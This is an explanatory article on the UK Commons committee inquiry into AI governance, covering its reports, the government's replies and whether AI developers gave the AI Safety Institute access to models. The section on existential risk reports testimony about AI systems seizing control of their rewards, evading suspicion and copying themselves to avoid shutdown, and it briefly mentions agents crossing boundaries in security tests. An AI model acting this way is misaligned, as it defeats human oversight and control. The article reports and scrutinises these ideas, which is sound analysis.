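# The influence and record of the House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI

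## The inquiry, what it asked for, and what counts as influence

Between October 2022 and May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of eleven MPs, examined how the United Kingdom should govern artificial intelligence. It published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August 2023, and a final one, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024. The committee broadly supported the government's plan to leave AI to each sector's existing regulator, but doubted that the plan would keep pace with the technology, or that the regulators had the powers and money to carry it out. It wanted ministers to be ready to legislate.

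It is hard to establish how much difference the inquiry made. A committee of this kind cannot force a government to act, and when a government does what a committee asked, it often has its own reasons for doing so.

### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of parliamentarians who investigate a subject on behalf of their House. The Commons has one for each government department. According to UK Parliament's official guide, *Select Committees*, each has up to eleven members and examines its department's spending, policies and administration. Ministers cannot sit on one, but former ministers can. Greg Clark, a Conservative and former business secretary, chaired the AI inquiry. Six of the eleven members were Conservatives, four were Labour and one belonged to the Scottish National Party, so the committee that criticised Conservative ministers had a Conservative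 majority.

A select committee's formal powers are weaker than they look on paper. It may "send for persons, papers and records", but according to the Institute for Government's explainer *Select committees*, it cannot use this power to compel ministers and is generally thought to have no means of enforcing it against anyone else. Only the House as a whole can punish a refusal. In practice committees rely on goodwill and the threat of embarrassment, which can be considerable. Amber Rudd, for example, resigned as home secretary in April 2018 after inadvertently misleading the Home Affairs Committee.

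Recommendations have no legal force either, but governments have undertaken to reply to each report, normally within two months. The reply has to come to Parliament before ministers give their considered view anywhere else. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), guidance for civil servants, allowed departments to defer a reply beyond six months only in exceptional circumstances. Ministers do not have to agree with the recommendations, but they have to give their position in writing, which MPs and journalists can then cite against them.

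The House of Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of all the select committees, reported in *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (2019) that departments regularly missed the two-month deadline for replying to reports. The government was also late in replying to both of the AI inquiry's reports. It answered the interim report in November 2023, somewhat more than two months after publication, and the final report in January 2025, more than seven months after publication and with a general election in between.

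### From launch to dissolution

The committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022 to examine how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and what the government proposed to do. The inquiry was fairly specialised, but it became topical after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

By the time of the interim report, the committee had published over 100 written submissions and questioned 24 people, including academic researchers, Microsoft and Google staff, and people whose work AI affected. The speed of events had surprised several of them. Sir Patrick Vallance, the former government chief scientific adviser, said that even people close to the field had not expected large generative models to do what they did. As a small test, the committee had ChatGPT write the report's opening paragraph, and concluded from the rather bland result that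 the technology was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working. It also warned readers against thinking of AI as machines that can improve themselves and make decisions independently, a view of AI's limits that has dated quickly.

The committee then took evidence from more witnesses, including ministers and officials, bringing the total to 33. Members travelled to Boston and Washington to meet public bodies, companies and researchers, and to Brussels to meet European Union institutions.

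Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. The committee agreed its final report the next day and published it on 28 May, two days before Parliament dissolved. Commons committees lose all their members at dissolution, so an unfinished report could have been published only if a new committee took it up after the election. The committee addressed its recommendations to "whoever is in Government after the General Election".

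Because of the timing, Labour ministers answered a report about a Conservative policy. Under Cabinet Office guidance, an incoming government reviews whatever reply officials have drafted for its predecessor. The MPs who had written the report no longer sat as a committee that could follow up on the reply, though the Liaison Committee had described follow-up as one of the simplest ways for a committee to increase its impact.

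### The plan under examination, and the committee's verdict

The government's AI white paper of March 2023 set out its plan, which rested on five principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; the organisations behind them should be suitably open about them and able to explain how they work; the systems should treat people fairly; someone should oversee them and answer for them; and people should be able to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy. Existing regulators would interpret these principles for their own fields, so the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with AI in banking and Ofcom with AI in broadcasting and online services. A central team in government would support them. The principles would not at first have a basis in statute, so regulators would apply them using their existing powers. If a harm fell between two regulators, or outside the remit of all of them,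 there might be no one to deal with it.

In August 2023 the committee welcomed this as "an initial effort" but thought it already risked falling behind. Members worried partly that if the European Union and the United States wrote their rules first, those rules might become the default even where Britain could have offered better ones. They therefore asked for a narrowly drawn AI bill in the next King's Speech, the annual statement of the government's legislative programme.

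Nine months later the committee was more relaxed about foreign rivals and more exact about domestic weaknesses. It found drawbacks in both the American and the European approach and thought Britain entitled to its own. On legislation it now asked the next government to be ready to act if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient, a softer request than the one it had made in 2023. Its attention had moved to whether the regulators could do the job:

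- **Powers.** The government had agreed to a gap analysis, a review of whether regulators have the powers and resources to deal with AI. The committee wanted the next government to finish it and act on the findings.
- **Coordination.** AI crosses regulatory boundaries, so a planned central steering committee should be able to guide regulators where their remits overlapped and, where necessary, direct them.
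- **Money.** Ministers had announced £10 million to help regulators prepare. The committee called this "clearly insufficient", particularly beside the revenues that leading AI developers earned in the UK alone. Ofcom was meanwhile taking on a large new set of duties under the Online Safety Act 2023.

The final report also covered the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The committee praised the institute's recruitment but was concerned by reports that developers had been slow to let it examine models before release.

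Both reports used the same list of problems, which the committee named the Twelve Challenges of AI Governance. The committee described them in 2023 and added an answer to each in 2024.

| Challenge | The problem, August 2023 | The committee's answer, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or prolong unacceptable prejudice | Developers and deployers must reduce the effects of biased data as well as admit to them |
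| Privacy | AI can identify people and exploit their data in unwelcome ways | Data protection rules must take account of what AI can now do |
| Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake someone's conduct, opinions or character | Hold to account those who make fakes and those who let them stand |
| Access to data | Few organisations hold the datasets that powerful AI needs | Treat access to data, responsibly managed, as a condition of a healthy industry |
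| Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Widen access |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this, and test the outputs |
| Open source | Open code may help transparency; closed code may make harms easier to regulate | Ask whether the market is diverse and competitive |
| Copyright | Some AI tools use other people's work | Government should broker a licensing framework |
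| Liability | It is unclear who answers for harm that a third party does with AI | Government and regulators should help to settle it, along with the courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Rely chiefly on education |
| International coordination | AI is a global technology | Cooperate, but do not count on a global regime |
| Existential | Some people think AI threatens human life | Do not ignore the risk, but concentrate on the present |

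The committee presented these answers as provisional illustrations of policy, and they differ a good deal in how much action they require. One can check later whether ministers brokered a licensing framework, but accepting that some models will remain unexplainable is an attitude rather than a task, so any score that counts the two equally will mislead.

### Four meanings of influence

A government **accepts** a recommendation when it agrees to it in its formal reply. The gap analysis was at this stage in May 2024, when ministers had agreed to it but the work was unfinished. Acceptance is the easiest form of influence to count. The best-known count is in *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London's Constitution Unit. *Selective Influence* covered seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010, and found that governments accepted around 40 per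 cent of the recommendations in its sample and implemented a similar proportion. Modest requests succeeded more often than calls for large policy changes. Derek Hawes's 1993 study of environmental policy had put acceptance at 60 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on what a committee asks for. An LSE blog article on the Public Accounts Committee, which checks whether departments spend money well, gives its acceptance rate as nearly 90 per cent, against 40 per cent for other departmental committees. The Public Accounts Committee mostly asks departments to run existing policies better, which ministers can agree to without giving anything up, so the gap doesn't mean it is more than twice as persuasive. Meg Hillier, who chaired it at the time of the Liaison Committee's inquiry, warned that treating acceptance as the main measure of a committee's quality would create a "perverse incentive".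 A committee could improve its score by asking for less. The 40 per cent figure is still a useful rough yardstick for the AI inquiry, provided one also considers the size of the requests that ministers granted.

**Implementation** means that someone has carried out the recommendation. For the gap analysis, that would mean a completed review and a decision to supply any powers it found regulators lacked. Benton and Russell cautioned that one cannot judge the success of recommendations without finding out what happened afterwards. In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion calling on the government to carry out every Public Accounts Committee recommendation it had accepted, and to explain to the House any that it had not carried out within a year. The Liaison Committee wanted every department to send its committee an annual account of progress, because small committee teams otherwise had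 to find this out themselves. A formal rejection is not conclusive, since a government can still adopt the idea two years later.

**Attribution** is the claim that the government did something because the committee asked for it. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 shows why this is hard to establish. The committee's interim report gave advice on the summit, including that ministers should invite as wide a range of countries as possible. But Sunak had announced the summit in June, before the report appeared, so the committee cannot take credit for the summit itself. At most it could claim some credit for the guest list, and only with evidence that ministers had been inclined to invite fewer countries.

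Good evidence of this sort is scarce. The Institute for Government looked for it in the parliament of 2010 to 2015 for its report *Select committees under scrutiny*, conducting over forty interviews and closely studying the Defence Committee, the Home Affairs Committee and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The report found that committees showed remarkably little interest in feedback on their own work, and that governments had little to gain from an evaluation that credited Parliament with an improvement. Without testimony from the people who took a decision, one can only compare dates and ask who else was pressing for the same measure. Research on the Commons Justice Committee in the same parliament gives another reason for caution. That committee shifted penal policy several times, mostly through inquiries on niche subjects or ones it had taken up first, but had less effect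 when it examined the government's flagship reforms. The AI inquiry began before the white paper, but from March 2023 it was examining a policy that ministers had already settled on and were promoting abroad.

A committee can also **set the agenda** by changing what politicians and officials discuss, even if ministers reject every recommendation. For example, including existential risk in a list of twelve governance problems gave MPs a parliamentary text to cite and ministers a reason to address the subject in a formal reply. This kind of influence can't be measured by counting recommendations. *The Role of Select Committees*, a chapter in Meg Russell and Daniel Gover's 2017 book on lawmaking at Westminster, traces it through twelve bills. Select committees have only a small formal role in legislation, because other committees examine bills line by line, but the chapter found that they had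 extensive influence, partly by putting subjects on the policy agenda or informing the MPs who later debated them. One official told Russell and Gover that a committee report carried weight because it was not the work of "just a maverick MP". The Institute for Government similarly concluded that an inquiry can have effects before it makes any recommendations.

Influence of this kind is the easiest to claim and the hardest to disprove. In its final report, the committee wrote that debates about regulating AI had "often centred around" its Twelve Challenges, citing its own interim report in a footnote. Better evidence would be ministers, other MPs or regulators taking up the list, or arguing in its terms, when they were not answering the committee.

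## Which recommendations governments accepted and carried out

Rishi Sunak's government answered the interim report's nine recommendations on 16 November 2023 (HC 248), and Keir Starmer's government answered the final report on 10 January 2025 (HC 591).

Both government replies were friendly, which makes them hard to interpret. In November 2023 ministers agreed with all of the Twelve Challenges and then listed what they were already doing about them, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. *AI Governance Update*, by the law firm Bristows, described much of the reply as a repetition of earlier statements. Ministers cited, among other measures, an advice service for businesses developing AI. The Institute for Government's explainer *Artificial intelligence* dates the announcement of that service to 19 September 2023, less than three weeks after the interim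 report, so officials can hardly have designed it in response.

The second reply had a similar problem. Ministers promised to support regulators through a new Regulatory Innovation Office and to give AISI a statutory basis, but SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) notes that both promises also appeared in the government's response to its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government published that response three days after HC 591.

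Specific requests are a better test. The table follows ten of them, leaving aside the call for an AI bill.

| Request | Ministers' reply | Result by late 2026 | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse gaps in regulators' powers and publish the findings | Agreed in February 2024 to do the analysis | Unclear whether anyone finished or published it | Probably helped to secure the promise |
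| A central body able to direct regulators | A steering committee, later a Regulatory Innovation Office | Some coordination, no reported power to direct | Ministers already planned to coordinate |
| Much more than £10 million for regulators | A general promise of resources | No known sum on the scale requested | One of several bodies asking |
| Quarterly reviews of AI regulation, laid before Parliament | No reported commitment | No known reviews | No visible effect |
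| A transparency standard for all public bodies sponsored by departments, from January 2025 | Agreed in part | Compulsory for departments and some other bodies | Already under way |
| Guidance on liability for harm done with AI | Pointed to existing work | No known general guidance | Ministers were already reviewing liability |
| A licensing framework for copyright | Pointed to existing work | Still in dispute in 2026 | No visible effect |
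| A single review of AI and jobs | Pointed to work by various bodies | No known review of the kind requested | No visible effect |
| A law against creating sexual deepfakes | Pointed to existing work | Passed in 2025 | Both main parties already wanted it |
| Names of developers that refused AISI access | Declined | No names published | Publicised the problem |

Governments fully carried out one of the ten requests, the deepfake law. They promised or partly carried out four more: the gap analysis, coordination, funding and the transparency standard. The success rate is therefore 10 per cent if only the deepfake law counts and 50 per cent if all five do, compared with the 40 per cent that Russell and Benton found for earlier committees. The comparison is only rough because the ten requests are a selection, chosen because they can be checked.

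The committee also made vague recommendations that governments address the Twelve Challenges, promote safe use of AI in public services, continue Britain's international work on AI, and keep empowering AISI to recruit. Ministers replied warmly on all these subjects. Counting these recommendations raises the total further, to nine out of fourteen, or 64 per cent, but adds no change that can be confidently traced to the committee.

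The official numbering makes this worse. Tom Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, counts 62 recommendations that the government answered in HC 591. That total seems to include conclusions that gave the government nothing to carry out, such as the committee's statement that it welcomed the Bletchley summit.

### Regulators' powers and money

The gap analysis is the best evidence that the committee changed what ministers promised. When the committee asked for one in August 2023, nobody had systematically checked whether regulators had adequate legal powers for AI. In February 2024, the government responded to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and promised to work with departments and regulators to review potential gaps. Greg Clark said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that his committee had called for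 this.

Others also wanted the gap analysis. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, had told the inquiry that she favoured a government function to look for gaps, and the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *What is the latest on the UK government's approach to regulating AI?*, said the analysis had been "notably missing" until ministers announced it. But the committee had made a precise request in a formal report, and ministers agreed to it within six months.

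It is unclear whether the government completed or published the analysis it had promised. A UK Parliament transcript records a minister telling a committee that the government was examining possible gaps in regulation and whether it would need legislation or more staff to fill them. By May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had concluded that there was no time to change regulators' powers before the election, and it asked the next government to publish the results as soon as practicable. According to Whittaker, ministers replied with a general defence of existing regulators, whom they considered "best placed" to deal with AI in most cases.

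In *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the government asked key regulators to set out by 30 April 2024 the AI risks in their fields, their expertise and their plans for the coming year. The responses they published were useful but a poor substitute for a gap analysis, because a regulator describing its own field has no particular reason to look for harms outside it. The four regulators that the committee examined most closely, including Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, had all said that they were well placed to respond to AI.

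In 2023 the committee also asked for stronger central coordination than the white paper offered, and ministers then announced a steering committee. In its final report, the committee said this group should be able to direct regulators. Labour's main response was the Regulatory Innovation Office. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the office's tasks include speeding up approvals and encouraging regulators to work together, which is different from telling two regulators which of them must act. Ministers' reluctance is understandable, because the committee also wanted them to respect regulators' independence, which is hard to reconcile with a power to direct them.

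The committee calculated that dividing the £10 million equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish plans for AI would give each about £714,000, or roughly 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. Those figures imply a turnover of about £8.4 billion, of which the full £10 million would be about 0.12 per cent.

The comparison shows little about what regulators needed, because Microsoft's turnover includes everything it sells in Britain and the equal division was only an illustration. Regulators' staffing and budgets were better evidence. According to *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, by the law firm Travers Smith, a House of Lords committee had found that numerous regulators, including Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, had no dedicated AI governance staff. Dawes told the Commons inquiry that Ofcom had worked under a flat cash cap for years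 and would need new resources if ministers gave it more to do on AI.

The committee suggested that ministers consider an industry levy. Ofcom already charges the companies it regulates, but the government caps Ofcom's spending, so a levy would not help it much unless the Treasury also raised the cap.

In January 2025 ministers promised regulators "the right expertise and resources", but there were no reports of a levy or of funding on the scale the committee wanted. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still referred to a commitment to boost regulators' capabilities, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even a large new grant would have been hard to credit to this committee alone, because another Lords committee and the Committee on Standards in Public Life had raised similar concerns about regulators' resources.

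### A transparency rule that was already on its way

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use and how these affect decisions. The government first published it in November 2021. In February 2024 ministers said every department would have to use it during that year, and that they would extend the requirement to the wider public sector "over time". Three months later the committee asked for all public bodies sponsored by departments to use the standard from 1 January 2025.

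Ministers just missed the deadline and narrowed the rule. On 17 December 2024 the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out who had to comply. The requirement covers departments, but it covers arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) only if they deliver public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. The standard is only recommended for everyone else, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Whittaker reports that the first group consisted of around 85 arm's-length bodies.

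The rule also covers only certain tools. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes organisations first identifying which of their tools are in scope, then publishing records for those. A tool is in scope if it interacts directly with the public or feeds into decisions that affect them. Software used purely for internal administration can therefore stay off the register. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but it leaves much to each organisation's judgement.

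A compulsory standard reached arm's-length bodies within weeks of the date the committee had proposed. But in the scope policy, officials traced the requirement to the previous government's announcement of February 2024, which came before the committee's final report. The committee may have encouraged officials to act faster, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Ministers were less forthcoming about the Incubator for AI, a team of technical specialists that builds AI tools for government departments. The committee wanted a full list of the pilots the incubator was running or supporting, the criteria for choosing them and the plan for judging whether they worked. Ministers replied that the incubator had taken on around 50 projects and that its website described some of them.

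### Deepfakes, copyright, liability and jobs

Parliament fully carried out the committee's recommendation on deepfakes, but this is weak evidence that the committee influenced the law. In April 2024 Sunak's government announced that it would make it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, and on 15 May the Commons added the offence to the Criminal Justice Bill. The committee welcomed this and asked the next government to introduce similar provisions if the bill ran out of time, which it did. Labour had promised a ban in its own manifesto, and Parliament created the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

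The committee had asked for a law that Conservative ministers had already drafted and Labour had independently promised. Campaigners were pressing for it too, and committee members attended a parliamentary event about a survey on sexual consent by *Glamour* magazine and the domestic violence charity Refuge. The law did not end the problem. *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, Beyond The Vote's log of the successor committee's work, lists a February 2026 letter from Ofcom about intimate deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

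Copyright was harder to settle because any solution would cost somebody money. AI developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The Intellectual Property Office had convened technology companies, researchers and the creative industries to negotiate a voluntary code, but they had failed to agree by February 2024. The committee argued that the delay benefited developers, who could keep using the material for free. It expected a settlement to include payment for past infringements, licences for future use and probably a new authority to run the scheme. It said ministers should impose a settlement if the parties could not agree.

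Labour's first proposal, which it put out for consultation in December 2024, instead favoured letting developers train on works they could lawfully access unless the owners had reserved their rights. The successor committee examined AI and copyright from January 2025 to March 2026, and ministers replied to a Lords report on the same subject in May 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI and copyright*. The discussions were still going on two years after the original committee had asked ministers to conclude them.

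On liability, the committee wanted ministers and regulators to publish guidance on who is responsible under existing law when AI causes harm, and to settle the question by statute where appropriate. The government was already reviewing liability. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government shared early findings with the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2024. The findings were that existing law could make it hard to hold AI developers to account, and that businesses using their models might be "on the hook" for risks they could neither fully understand nor reduce. If that is right, guidance would have limited value, because it could clarify that a business bears the risk but could not move the risk to the company that built the model.

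On jobs, the committee asked for a single independent review, modelled on Matthew Taylor's 2017 review of working practices, which had led to changes in the law. According to Wiggin, ministers responded by describing various bodies' existing work on AI's effects on the labour market. Some of that work may be good, but a dedicated review would have given ministers one set of proposals to accept or refuse in public, which was much of the reason for wanting one.

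### Naming the companies that refused access

The committee's most confrontational request concerned AISI. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading AI developers agreed to work with governments on testing models for the most extreme risks before release. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called this a "landmark agreement" in evidence to the committee the following month. Testing before release matters because the developer can still fix or withhold the model. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee that relying solely on companies' own tests would let them mark their own homework.

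But the agreement was voluntary, and AISI had no power to demand access to a model. On 17 April 2024 MPs asked Donelan which models AISI would test, and she did not confirm any. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-release access to a model, Gemini. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. In May AISI published results for five models, all of them already publicly available.

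The committee acknowledged that the reports it relied on might be wrong. It asked ministers to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, what the tests involved, what they found, and whether developers had made or refused to make changes as a result. It also asked which models AISI had been unable to obtain and why. The scheme was voluntary, so public embarrassment was about the only penalty available. The committee said the government should name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's justification.

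According to Whittaker, ministers said in January 2025 that AISI was working with multiple developers, but declined to publish many of the details, which they said were commercially sensitive. Wiggin adds that work was continuing on agreements for access before and after release, so some of these arrangements were apparently still under negotiation fourteen months after the Bletchley summit.

Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold some test results, which could reveal an unreleased model's abilities to competitors, but a much weaker reason to conceal a company's refusal to take part. Ministers could have argued more convincingly that AISI depended on companies' goodwill and might get fewer models if it shamed those that hesitated. But keeping refusals secret would also prevent the public from telling whether the voluntary system was working.

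Later governments gave more information, but seldom what the committee had requested. In October 2025 Narayan said that AISI had tested over 30 models since its foundation, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave the same figure the following April. The figure combines tests before and after release, so it does not show how many models AISI tested early enough to influence their release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had provided early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Parallel Parliament records Narayan's reply that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing.

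In May 2026 a minister went further, telling Parliament that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", including Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If that means every company handed over its models for testing, access had improved greatly since Politico's report. But "engaged with" could also describe a company that talked to AISI and gave it little to test, or one that gave it a model only days before launch.

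Pre-deployment testing was still voluntary in August 2026. By then, AI agents had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity tests, and the case for making testing compulsory was getting more attention. Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

It is hard to give the committee much credit for any improvement. Companies had made their promise at Bletchley before the committee complained, and the press had already embarrassed those that were slow to keep it. The committee added a formal demand for disclosure, which ministers refused. Public knowledge of which companies had withheld models in early 2024 still comes largely from the Politico report that prompted the demand.

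## Existential risk on the parliamentary record

Ministers wanted AISI to test models before release because they had come to take very large dangers from AI seriously. The most extreme is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The committee heard about it at the inquiry's first public hearing, in January 2023, and made it the last of the Twelve Challenges that August.

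Neither event means that the MPs agreed with the warning. Committees publish witnesses' evidence whether or not the members believe it, and they can list a problem because other people worry about it. The committee gave its own opinion of existential risk only in May 2024, when it judged the probability low.

### What Osborne and Cohen told MPs

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science there. Osborne thought ChatGPT was very far from human intelligence, and said it could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster.

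He introduced the underlying problem while answering a question about bias. Even with perfect data, he said, an AI pursues the goal that people specify, which may differ from the one they want. He illustrated this with the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The rescues became suspiciously frequent, and the dog turned out to be pushing children in.

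Cohen said that "superhuman" AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every task, "could kill everyone". He compared the way developers train AI to training a dog with treats, which works only while the trainer controls the treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself, and a bear would probably take the bag by force. He argued that an AI able to seize control of its own rewards would gain more by doing so than by doing what people asked. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for humans. If Cohen is right, a training method that makes weak systems obedient would lead a strong one to take over, so an AI's good behaviour now is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is more capable.

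Cohen's argument depends heavily on whether a trained AI seeks reward for its own sake. Training might instead leave it with habits that happened to earn rewards, and it would have no particular reason to drop them if it found a way to get the reward directly. MPs did not ask about this. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not simply pull the plug. Cohen said that today they could, but that a much cleverer system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to another machine. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and moved on. Aaron Bell compared the concern to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that close study by academics had dispelled the worry about CERN but not the one about AI.

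Cohen did not think all AI was dangerous. In his view, systems that only predict, or that imitate people, would not behave in this way. He wanted governments to regulate "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" by controlling how developers designed them, because he thought inspecting a finished model's reasoning was unlikely to work. The committee did not take up this proposal in either report.

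Bell doubted that countries would keep to global rules. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone, including anyone who might want to press it. If every country understood this, none would race to reach it. But governments and companies disagree about what the button does. Osborne had some hope because countries had regulated nuclear weapons fairly well for decades. If they came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, he said, they might agree on similar arrangements. He also thought an arms race was already under way, both between the United States and China and among technology companies.

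Neither man committed to a date. Osborne thought AI might match or far exceed human abilities this century. Cohen saw a small chance of something like his scenario within five years, and some chance that it would not come for another 60.

Press coverage made the evidence sound more certain than it was. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* quoted Osborne as saying that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, omitting his "if", and attributed to him Cohen's remark about AI outwitting people geopolitically. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* attributed Osborne's nuclear comparison to Cohen, and *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, attributed the words "kill everyone" to the Oxford researchers collectively. Computer Weekly led instead on Osborne's warning that companies were abandoning safeguards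 to keep up with their competitors. Cohen's most alarming sentence was widely reported, but The Independent did not mention that he thought regulation could prevent the outcome while leaving most AI alone.

### How the committee turned evidence into a challenge

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, sent the inquiry written evidence about dangers that do not require an AI with aims of its own. They warned that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause unintended military escalation, and undermine nuclear deterrence. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises their recommendations: expert bodies to support regulators and find gaps in their coverage, international work on shared risks, and possibly cross-sector regulation that anticipates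 extreme risks. The last idea fitted poorly with the government's preference for leaving AI to each sector's regulator.

In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put these dangers and Cohen's under one heading. "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", it wrote, and if that was possible, governance needed to protect national security. Protecting national security is slightly different from protecting human life. National security policy deals mostly with hostile states, terrorists and spies, so it suits the dangers that Whittlestone and Moulange described. It suits Cohen's less well, because the threat there comes from a system that a company may have built for ordinary commercial reasons.

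The supporting discussion was rather loose. The committee quoted Ian Hogarth, whom ministers had appointed to run what became AISI, on "God-like AI" that might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. It then said that Matt Clifford, a government adviser, thought "such a prospect" would soon be realistic. But in the words it quoted, Clifford spoke of models that within two years could kill "many humans, not all humans". The committee also printed Cohen's remedy, the button on Mars, but left out the treats, which were his reasoning for why a remedy was needed.

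It balanced the warnings with two sceptics. Joelle Pineau, vice-president of AI research at Meta, thought that talk of AI matching human abilities took "the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, suggested that what sounds like bad science fiction may be just that. Neither remark shows an error in Cohen's reasoning, since Pineau objected to the attention the idea received and Heaven to how it sounded.

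In paragraph 16 of the same report, the committee warned against seeing AI as "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", explaining that humans instruct the tool and use its output. This is harder to reconcile with the twelfth challenge. The explanation was a fair description of ChatGPT in mid-2023, but the committee did not limit it to the AI of that time. If it were true of AI in general, the worry about losing control would be unfounded, because a tool that decides nothing can't seize control. The word "sentient" also confused matters, since Cohen's argument does not require an AI to feel anything.

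The committee was "unconvinced" that developers could be made to pause work on certain types of AI while regulation caught up, but it gave no detailed reasons. It added that ministers could not responsibly ignore AI leaders' calls for regulation, though companies with a strong position sometimes use regulation to keep rivals out.

When Greg Clark presented the report, he described risks "ranging from personal privacy to national security" and did not dwell on extinction, according to a statement carried by Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report*. *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI* (Cozier, 2023) gave existential risk far more prominence. Its headline made a guarded entry in a list of twelve sound like the committee's main demand.

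### The committee's own judgement in 2024

Clifford appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, a week after representing the prime minister at the Bletchley summit. He was calmer than his earlier remark suggested. He said that the risk from existing models was relatively low, but that developers would soon release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do. He wanted to know who would have access to these abilities and whether the systems would do what their users intended. He described handing more and more of society and the economy over to AI as a potentially more catastrophic risk.

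By its final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had better material on how people might lose control of AI. It cited a government paper that distinguished two routes: people might gradually hand important decisions to AI and struggle to take them back, or AI systems might seek influence for themselves, as in Cohen's scenario. The committee also cited the interim scientific report for the Seoul summit, which found no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might happen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to that report, wanted a treaty requiring developers to build in an off-switch.

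The committee concluded that the government's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability", in the March 2023 white paper, "appears to be accurate". This conclusion was weakly supported, because the committee had just cited experts who could not agree on the probability, and it did not explain what it meant by low. If it meant one in a thousand, the expected loss would still be about eight million lives, and preventing that is not obviously a lower priority than preventing many of the harms regulators deal with.

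The committee recommended that regulators concentrate on AI's present effects and that the national security services, supported by AISI, take the main responsibility for existential risk. If the risk became more acute, the committee said, governments should discuss it at international meetings such as the AI summits. The recommendation for regulators is sensible, because a regulator such as Ofcom can do little to prevent human extinction. But the security services work largely in secret, which would make it harder for Parliament to see what they were doing about the risk. The committee also failed to say who would decide that the risk had become more acute, or how. It had been more careful about AI legislation in general, asking ministers to set out what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it.

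### Who raised the subject before and after

The committee did not introduce existential risk to British politics. Ministers discussed it in the white paper five months before the committee's interim report. In May 2023 AI researchers and developers signed a public statement on the risk. In June Sunak announced the summit, and ministers appointed Hogarth, who had already warned about the risk in the *Financial Times*. Cohen's evidence came before the white paper, but it is not known to have influenced the officials who wrote the paper.

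Cohen may not have been the first person to raise the subject in Parliament. The Independent noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI destroys humanity to make paperclips, was nearly 20 years old. Metcalfe had set up an all-party group on AI in 2016, though mainly over worries about jobs. Only a full search of Hansard and older committee reports could establish who raised it first.

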